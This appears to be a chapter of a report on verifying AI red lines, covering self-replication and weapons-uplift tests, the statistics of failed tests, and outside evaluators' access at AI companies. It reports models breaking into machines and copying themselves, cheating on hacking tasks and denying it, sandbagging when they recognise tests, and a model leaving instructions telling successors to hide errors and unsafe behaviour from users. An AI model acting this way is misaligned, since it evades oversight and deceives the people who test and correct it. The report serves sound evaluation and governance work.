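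Results on RepliBench rose quickly over the same period. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute warned that the evaluations are simplified versions of real actions and that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete the stages one after another without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only $0.6^4 \approx 13$ per cent of the time. The institute also found that models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on computers and staying there. It designed RepliBench mainly to rule replication out, reasoning that a model that can't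 do the individual tasks probably can't replicate. A score of 60 per cent removes much of that reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the model can replicate.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, combined the parts in a single test. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put a model on one machine and told it to break into another and set up a working copy of an AI model and its scaffold there. They tracked eight milestones. The table shows results for two of them, excluding runs in which the model refused.

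| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

Results for each milestone are far more useful to a verifier than a single pass rate. Opus 4 broke in every time but almost never finished, because it failed at the copying. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, could usually do the copying too.

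The measured success rate also depends on how testers count refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it cooperated, or a third. It refused another 46 times, so its success rate over all runs was only 15 per cent. A third is the better figure for a red line on capability, since refusals reflect the model's safeguards. The 15 per cent figure would be more relevant to a rule about how the model behaves in service, although no ordinary customer makes this request.

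The Claude and GPT models, however, did not copy themselves. Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, because outsiders have no access to the Claude and GPT weights. Opus 4.6's result shows that it can set up a large AI model on a machine it has broken into, but to copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and they don't need to steal their weights because those are already public. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

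The researchers put a security flaw in each target machine and gave the model its address. The targets had none of the defences that a real company would have. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues accept much of this. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips, and they did not test whether the model could do this.

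Anthropic's own self-replication experiments, announced on 12 October 2026, have a similar gap. According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, the company found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. It also ran a small Google model on 15 cheap Android TV boxes and reported that models could replicate across this simplified network. Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, adds that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the process in tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic predicted that, at the historical rate of improvement, models could replicate across the internet by the end of 2026. Some experts dismissed this as "vendor exaggeration".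 The prediction deserves less weight than the experiments because it is an extrapolation.

A verifier applying the IDAIS wording could probably now report that several open-weight models can copy themselves without human help once someone directs them to a vulnerable machine. None of these experiments shows that a model could find such machines on its own or last long on a defended network.

### Weapons uplift in the laboratory

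A model can spread between computers without any physical work, but a person has to make a weapon, so tests of weapons capability can measure how much a model helps people. In one study, the AI Security Institute asked people without a science background to write a procedure for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with those who had only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. The effect is large, but it was measured only on a written task.

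Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people near Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Participants received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

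The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. After the laboratory work had ended, but before anyone knew who had been in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body. Hong and colleagues report that it advised on the design but had no authority over it.

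The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached the step with AI than without it in 21 of them. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it.

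The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation from the raw counts puts the effect of AI on the main outcome somewhere between 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better. Under the invented chemical-weapons rule in the previous section, which set a threshold of 10 points and a warning level of 5, a result like this would show that the models had not crossed the threshold, but it would not show whether they had reached the warning level.

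The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants used the newest models then on sale. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 when OpenAI released it two weeks before the trial ended. But they published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Palisade's figures for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 show how much can change in nine months, at least on computer tasks.

Hong and colleagues also leave open how much AI would help someone more skilled at using it. Their participants had four hours of training in AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters more than reading about it. People with laboratory experience might get much more out of the same models because they could spot the models' mistakes. Specialised biology software might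 help too. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, and it does not show that the models of late 2026 are safe.

Still, it is the best public evidence on the question. Hong and colleagues suggest that high scores on tests of knowledge, including some in 2026 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, may overstate how much models help beginners in a physical laboratory. For DNA assembly, for example, participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

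Hardly any of this evidence concerns chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute's chemistry scores, which show that models know a lot of chemistry, come from more than 280 questions on general chemistry, experiment design and laboratory technique. PhD-level experts average 48 per cent on them. Hong and colleagues studied only biology, and growing cells has little in common with making a toxic chemical. OpenAI and Anthropic each put chemical and biological weapons in one category, which makes it easy to overlook how much of the public evidence is biological. Governments may hold secret results on chemical weapons, but an international verifier could not count on seeing them. To check a ban on chemical-weapons uplift, it would need to run its own trial, using a harmless chemical task of similar difficulty.

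### When a pass is strong evidence

A single genuine success proves that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure proves much less, and the difference comes out in the ratio that says how far a pass should shift a verifier's opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{model has the capability})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{model lacks it})}.$$

Suppose a capable model passes a test only 30 per cent of the time because elicitation is mediocre, while an incapable one passes by fluke 1 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 30, whereas a failure multiplies them by about 0.7. Mediocre elicitation is therefore good enough if testers only need to be able to trust a pass, provided that incapable models almost never pass.

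Cheating can make a model's success on these tests misleading. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules on hacking tasks, in which a model proves success by finding a hidden string of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the string by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure, though it may have shown a different and equally worrying one. Testers therefore have to read the record of each successful run before they count it.

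A model may also pass a test from memory if the questions and answers appeared online and were included in its training data. The institute keeps its question sets private to prevent this and for security. Palisade published its test environments, prompts and records so that other researchers can repeat the experiment. However, developers may end up training future models on the material, so a verifier who reused it unchanged could not be sure that a pass reflected skill. An international body could avoid this problem by writing new tasks for each inspection and letting the parties examine them afterwards.

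The most common weakness is that the stand-in task omits the hardest step, so passing it is easier than carrying out the threat. Pan and colleagues gave their models a prepared machine, and Air and colleagues gave theirs an address and an easy target. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and the participants practised the tasks separately rather than carrying one product through from start to finish. Testers of self-replication could reduce this weakness by building a large sealed network with real defences and only a few suitable machines, and making the model search for them. For weapons, the missing steps include obtaining dangerous materials and working in secret, and no ethics board would let volunteers try those.

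## Why a failed test does not prove that a capability is absent

To verify a red line on a capability, someone has to check that a model cannot do a particular task. If the model fails the task in a few tests, that is weak evidence that it cannot do it.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a model fails all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes. By convention, statisticians take as the upper limit the value of $p$ that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

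$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the same bound that applied to clean records of a model's conduct. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well for more than about 30 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
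|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The AI Security Institute usually makes ten attempts, and a model that fails all of them could still have a success rate of about one in four. Even after 300 failures, a rate of 1 per cent remains possible, which would mean about ten successes in 1,000 real attempts. That low rate matters if a model can keep trying to replicate itself, because it needs to succeed only once.

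Ruling out rarer successes takes a lot more testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 clean trials to exclude a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and nearly 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. These counts assume independent trials, but testers often write many questions from one template, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. If each template yields $m$ questions and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, a rough correction is

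$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 25 questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, 300 failures provide as much evidence as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the model's success rate rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. When an expert sends a model a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

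Outsiders often cannot apply the formula to the zero scores that developers publish. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google gave Gemini between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. Five failures leave open a success rate as high as 45 per cent, and 30 failures leave open one as high as 9.5 per cent, yet a developer would record both tasks as unsolved. A reported "0%" may also be a small number rounded down. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

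*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that partly makes up for the shortage of trials. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, including when the unwanted behaviour was helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. However, the extrapolation only covers queries like the ones in the sample.

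### Failures on the way to a larger goal

Testers often divide a threat such as self-replication into stages and start a model at the beginning of each one. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues did this with two Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten attempts at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues asked how many attempts a model with these results could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent.

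How many attempts the forty failed runs cover depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the runs cover 185 attempts (at 97.5 per cent confidence, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt). If it keeps its progress, the four successes need not be consecutive, and the runs cover only 10 attempts. Replication is probably closer to the second case, since a model that fails to install itself on a server still has the money it used to rent one.

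Both figures assume that the model does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, that it does not improve with practice, and that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test cannot confirm the first assumption.

### The same model with different software

Running more attempts does not correct for poor elicitation. If the scaffold is bad, 300 runs give a precise estimate of how the model performs with that scaffold, but they do not measure how it would perform with a better one.

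ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. It doesn't test anything dangerous, but it has produced a clear recent example of a test missing a capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for one model with two harnesses, the organisation's term for scaffolds. The standard harness let the model carry forward whatever notes it chose to write, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7 per cent. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories into summaries, and the best score rose to 99.9 per cent. At the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. The best run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the other, so spending more would not have revealed the gap.

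OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

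OpenAI's staff investigated because the low score puzzled them. Developers and regulators both welcome a low score on a weapons test, so they have less reason to look for a fault in the scaffold.

The same thing has happened with a dangerous skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaws in its first published test. Another team then gave it a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

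ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, because it considers the standard one fairer for comparing companies. An international verifier's member states would probably insist on identical tests, but a uniform harness may suit one country's models and hold back another's. For a red line on capability, it would be better to use the best harness available for each model, and the verifier may need the developer's help to find it.

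### What counts as a failure

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that cheats. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

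| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is cautious when testing whether a model has a skill but not when testing whether it lacks one. A model that cheated might have succeeded honestly, yet its attempt is counted as evidence of inability. Leaving out those attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

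METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable basis for an expert opinion, but a verifier could not present the conclusion as a result of the test.

Some tests are too short for the strongest models. METR considers 270 hours far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting with the better harness, so the games can no longer measure the limit of its ability. A test can support a claim of inability only while models still fail it. To keep up, testers need tasks that take people weeks, and they have to pay experts to do the tasks to find out how long people need.

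### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model, with the tools it had when tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists changes after release that may call for new tests. The developer may connect the model to web search or other software, train it further for a particular field, let it accept longer documents, or allow customers to train it themselves. Outsiders can also make new tests necessary by publishing better agent software, even if the model itself stays the same.

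A failed test is weakest as evidence that a capability is absent when the model is open-weight. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers who have the weights are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. The attackers also have much more time. A verifier who certifies that such a model lacks a capability is in effect predicting that nobody who downloads it will ever find a way to elicit that capability.

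### Models that recognise a test

All these problems would exist even if models always tried their hardest, but a model may not do so if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways such a model may respond. It may appear safer and more cooperative than it is, or it may underperform on capability tests. Researchers call the second response sandbagging, and it can directly undermine claims that a model lacks a capability.

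Signs that models recognise when they are being tested are no longer rare. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. These are different models, so the figures do not measure a trend in any one of them. A model can also recognise a test without underperforming on it.

If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, its 300 failures all result from one policy. The trials are then not independent, so the bound of $3/n$ no longer applies. Kaur makes a similar argument about combining several kinds of test. If the same policy governs the model's answers in all of them, more tests cannot reveal more than the policy allows.

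METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release cannot determine whether it had, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### How OpenAI has acted on inconclusive tests

Developers sometimes respond to this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous before they have proof. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its new product, ChatGPT agent, High for biological and chemical capability. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear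 Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers.

Nobody has established whether the biological rating was correct. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with models from the same summer, but it was too small to settle the question.

A later case turned out differently, at least by OpenAI's own account. After announcing on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the company expanded its testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. Two weeks later,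 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's definition, this means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many strongly defended targets, without a human directing it at every stage.

If OpenAI had waited for that finding, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model under its ordinary security rules. An outside verifier could not rely on a company to be this cautious voluntarily. It would need a rule requiring such caution, for example one that treats a red line as crossed unless the model convincingly fails the test.

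### Getting more out of a failed test

One remedy is to train a model on the task before testing it. Training rewards correct answers, which makes it harder for the model to deliberately underperform and brings out skills that ordinary prompts miss. A failure after this training is much stronger evidence that the capability is absent. If the model succeeds, testers may not know whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. That distinction matters little for an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights could train it the same way.

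Barnett and Thiergart accept that training a model on examples may work where people can supply good ones, such as known software vulnerabilities. It doesn't work for skills that people lack, such as finding kinds of vulnerability that nobody has discovered, because there would be no examples to train the model on.

Testers can also measure how good their own procedure is, by trying it on a reference model that they know has the capability. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the procedure exposes a capable model and $q_0$ the chance that it wrongly flags an incapable one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by

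$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

In one of Kaur's invented examples, a procedure exposes 90 per cent of capable models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of incapable ones. A clean result then cuts the odds that a model has the capability to a ninth of their earlier value. If the procedure instead flags 85 per cent of incapable models, a clean result cuts the odds only to two-thirds. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures expose them. The method has two limits. A model that recognises tests may be harder to expose than the reference model was, and building a reference model for a capability that no model yet has would itself cross the red line.

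Sandbagging might be easier to detect from inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deception in AI, argues that external evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Hobbhahn, who works there, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. A verifier could use experiments like this to check whether a clean result depends on the model recognising the test. Such experiments cannot yet show that a skill is absent, and statisticians have not agreed how far their findings should shift anyone's opinion. They also require access that embedded evaluators would have but most outside testers do not. O'Brien recommends a simpler measure, which is to ensure that people can still read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

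Safety margins allow for some of the remaining error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they choose a margin, in either effective compute or months, and look for a test result that would show that a model is at least that far from the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart object that this relies on weaker precursor skills appearing well before the dangerous one. The gap may be shorter than expected, or the same advance may produce both at once.

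Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly successive models can go from well below a threshold to above it. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4, both without the improved settings. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent even with the less favourable of its two harnesses. A developer that had considered 7.8 per cent safely below a threshold of 50 would have had no further warning before a model crossed it.

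A margin also limits how long a verifier can wait between tests:

$$t_{\text{between tests}} + t_{\text{testing}} < t_{\text{margin}}.$$

Suppose a margin covers six months of progress and a full test takes two months. The verifier must then start a new test less than four months after the last one ended. AISI suggests linking tests to events as well as dates, and retesting when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer changes the system substantially, or when outside research makes new capabilities available. That would catch changes that a fixed schedule misses, provided somebody has a duty to report them. Retesting helps least with open-weight models, because other people already have the weights by the time a new scaffold reveals a dangerous skill.

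### Can an argument from inability amount to proof?

Since no single test can prove that a capability is absent, many researchers would ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case that rests on what the model cannot do is called an inability argument. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to state and defend its assumptions.

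*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains how to argue that a model lacks a capability. The developer identifies the capabilities each threat would require, including which of them depend on others, and then designs tasks to measure them. Sometimes a model's design makes the argument easy. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, cannot process sound because it has no audio input. Such arguments get weaker as models become more autonomous, because an agent might acquire the missing tool.

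The best argument for accepting a strong inability case as proof is that other fields don't demand certainty. Medical regulators don't reject a drug trial because it might have missed a rare side effect. They ask how many patients took part and how carefully the researchers looked. Similarly, it would be pedantic not to call a model incapable if it failed by a wide margin after an independent team had tested it with the best known scaffolds, trained it on the task and checked the test procedure on a reference model. Kaur adds that a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm is common enough to expect in a test. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators don't need to find everything a model can do, as long as they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. This is demanding but possible in principle if the weights are secure.

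On the other side, they argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance. Adding patients to a drug trial reduces the uncertainty, but repeating an AI test does not show what the model could achieve with a different scaffold. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. It might even learn a missing skill during a task from the material it is working with. The risk is greatest with a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester found.

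An inability argument claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) says such arguments can be strong if the developer shows a large margin of safety, but expects them to work poorly as models improve. An AI system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as making enough money on the internet to keep copies of itself running. An inability argument is therefore good enough to clear the many models far below a red line, which lets a verifier concentrate on the few near it, but it does not prove that those few lack the capability. Even with full access to Astra, OpenAI could not make an inability argument about cyberattacks in August 2026.

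How much doubt to accept depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which statistics cannot settle. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The evidence must then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate would take 915 clean trials, and distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from half that rate would take about 92,000.

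Governments have disagreed before about how much uncertainty to accept when verifying a ban. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they did not set either number. Both were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

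## What access outside evaluators get inside AI companies

Even a developer with full access to its own model may be unable to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and an outside verifier usually has far less access. The developer decides which versions the verifier may test and for how long, and which documents and employees it may consult. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened these limits by inviting in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. So far, only Anthropic's arrangement comes fairly close to that description.

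### Four levels of access

Many outside testers can only send a model requests and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for white-box access as well, because it can help explain why a model behaved as it did. A verifier may also want to examine checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), question staff, and read internal records.

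| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | The model on sale refuses a dangerous request |
| Model internals | Read hidden reasoning, examine the network, train it further | The model lacks a capability even after a serious effort to bring it out |
| Training data and checkpoints | Test earlier versions and see what training rewarded | Training did not encourage a prohibited behaviour |
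| Staff and records | Question employees, read logs and incident reports | The company kept its own rules, including in internal use |

Querying a model can be enough to show that it has crossed a red line on capability, but showing that it has not usually requires deeper access. To check a red line on development activity, evaluators need training records, even if they know the finished model well. No amount of access to the developer would show whether a red line on human use, such as social scoring, has been crossed, because the violation happens at the customer's organisation.

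The length of access also affects what evaluators can find. Before a model's release, some outside reviewers have had no access, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. An evaluator can run existing tests in a few days, but designing new ones or discovering that a scaffold was holding the model back takes longer.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine a model's entire development. It is particularly concerned about subversion, in which a model works against its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on either. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the problem into training, evaluations and internal use, and testing the released model covers only part of that.

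Training comes first because it can create the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts it scores highly. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI showed that, as this training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tests only the finished model might see no trace of this, particularly if the model has learned to behave well when it recognises a test. An evaluator with the checkpoints and training records can look for when the behaviour appeared and which reward encouraged it.

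The other gap is internal use. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff often use it to write code and help build the next one. If the model weakened its successor's safeguards during that time, a test just before release would come too late.

The argument is strongest for red lines on behaviour, especially the IDAIS line against systems that mislead their regulators. It is weaker for chemical-weapons uplift, where the main concern is how much the strongest version can help someone, although testing checkpoints could give earlier warning.

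Apollo Research accepts that a developer understands its own training runs better than any outsider. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist organisation can spread the cost over several developers. By its own account, this works only if such reviews become normal, because an arrangement with a single cooperative company would not support the specialists.

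### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the information and report their evidence and conclusions.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions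 without revealing what they cover.

The exclusions affect some red lines more than others. Without customer data, METR cannot see what a model did for customers, so it has to judge deployed behaviour from tests and from Anthropic's internal use. The limit on architecture information would make it harder to check a rule about how developers design a system. If the number of weights counts as architecture, METR also could not calculate training compute from the model's size and would have to use chip records instead.

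Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR's terms are the most generous. In the lowest tier, evaluators do a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

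SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the expertise most relevant to the chemical-weapons red line, but it is currently in the lowest access tier and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

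These terms appear to have improved late in the negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations, each with its own subject and terms.

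Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study subversion. They can examine relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, and they can query checkpoints. UA.News reports that this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult, but it has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

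According to Apollo's disclosure, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, Apollo is under an unusual restriction that bars it from publishing what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers have some idea of where to look.

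METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also tentatively agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw reasoning. Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board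 will receive the full version. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, although the details are not final.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This is closer to consulting than to verification, a view thezvi shares.

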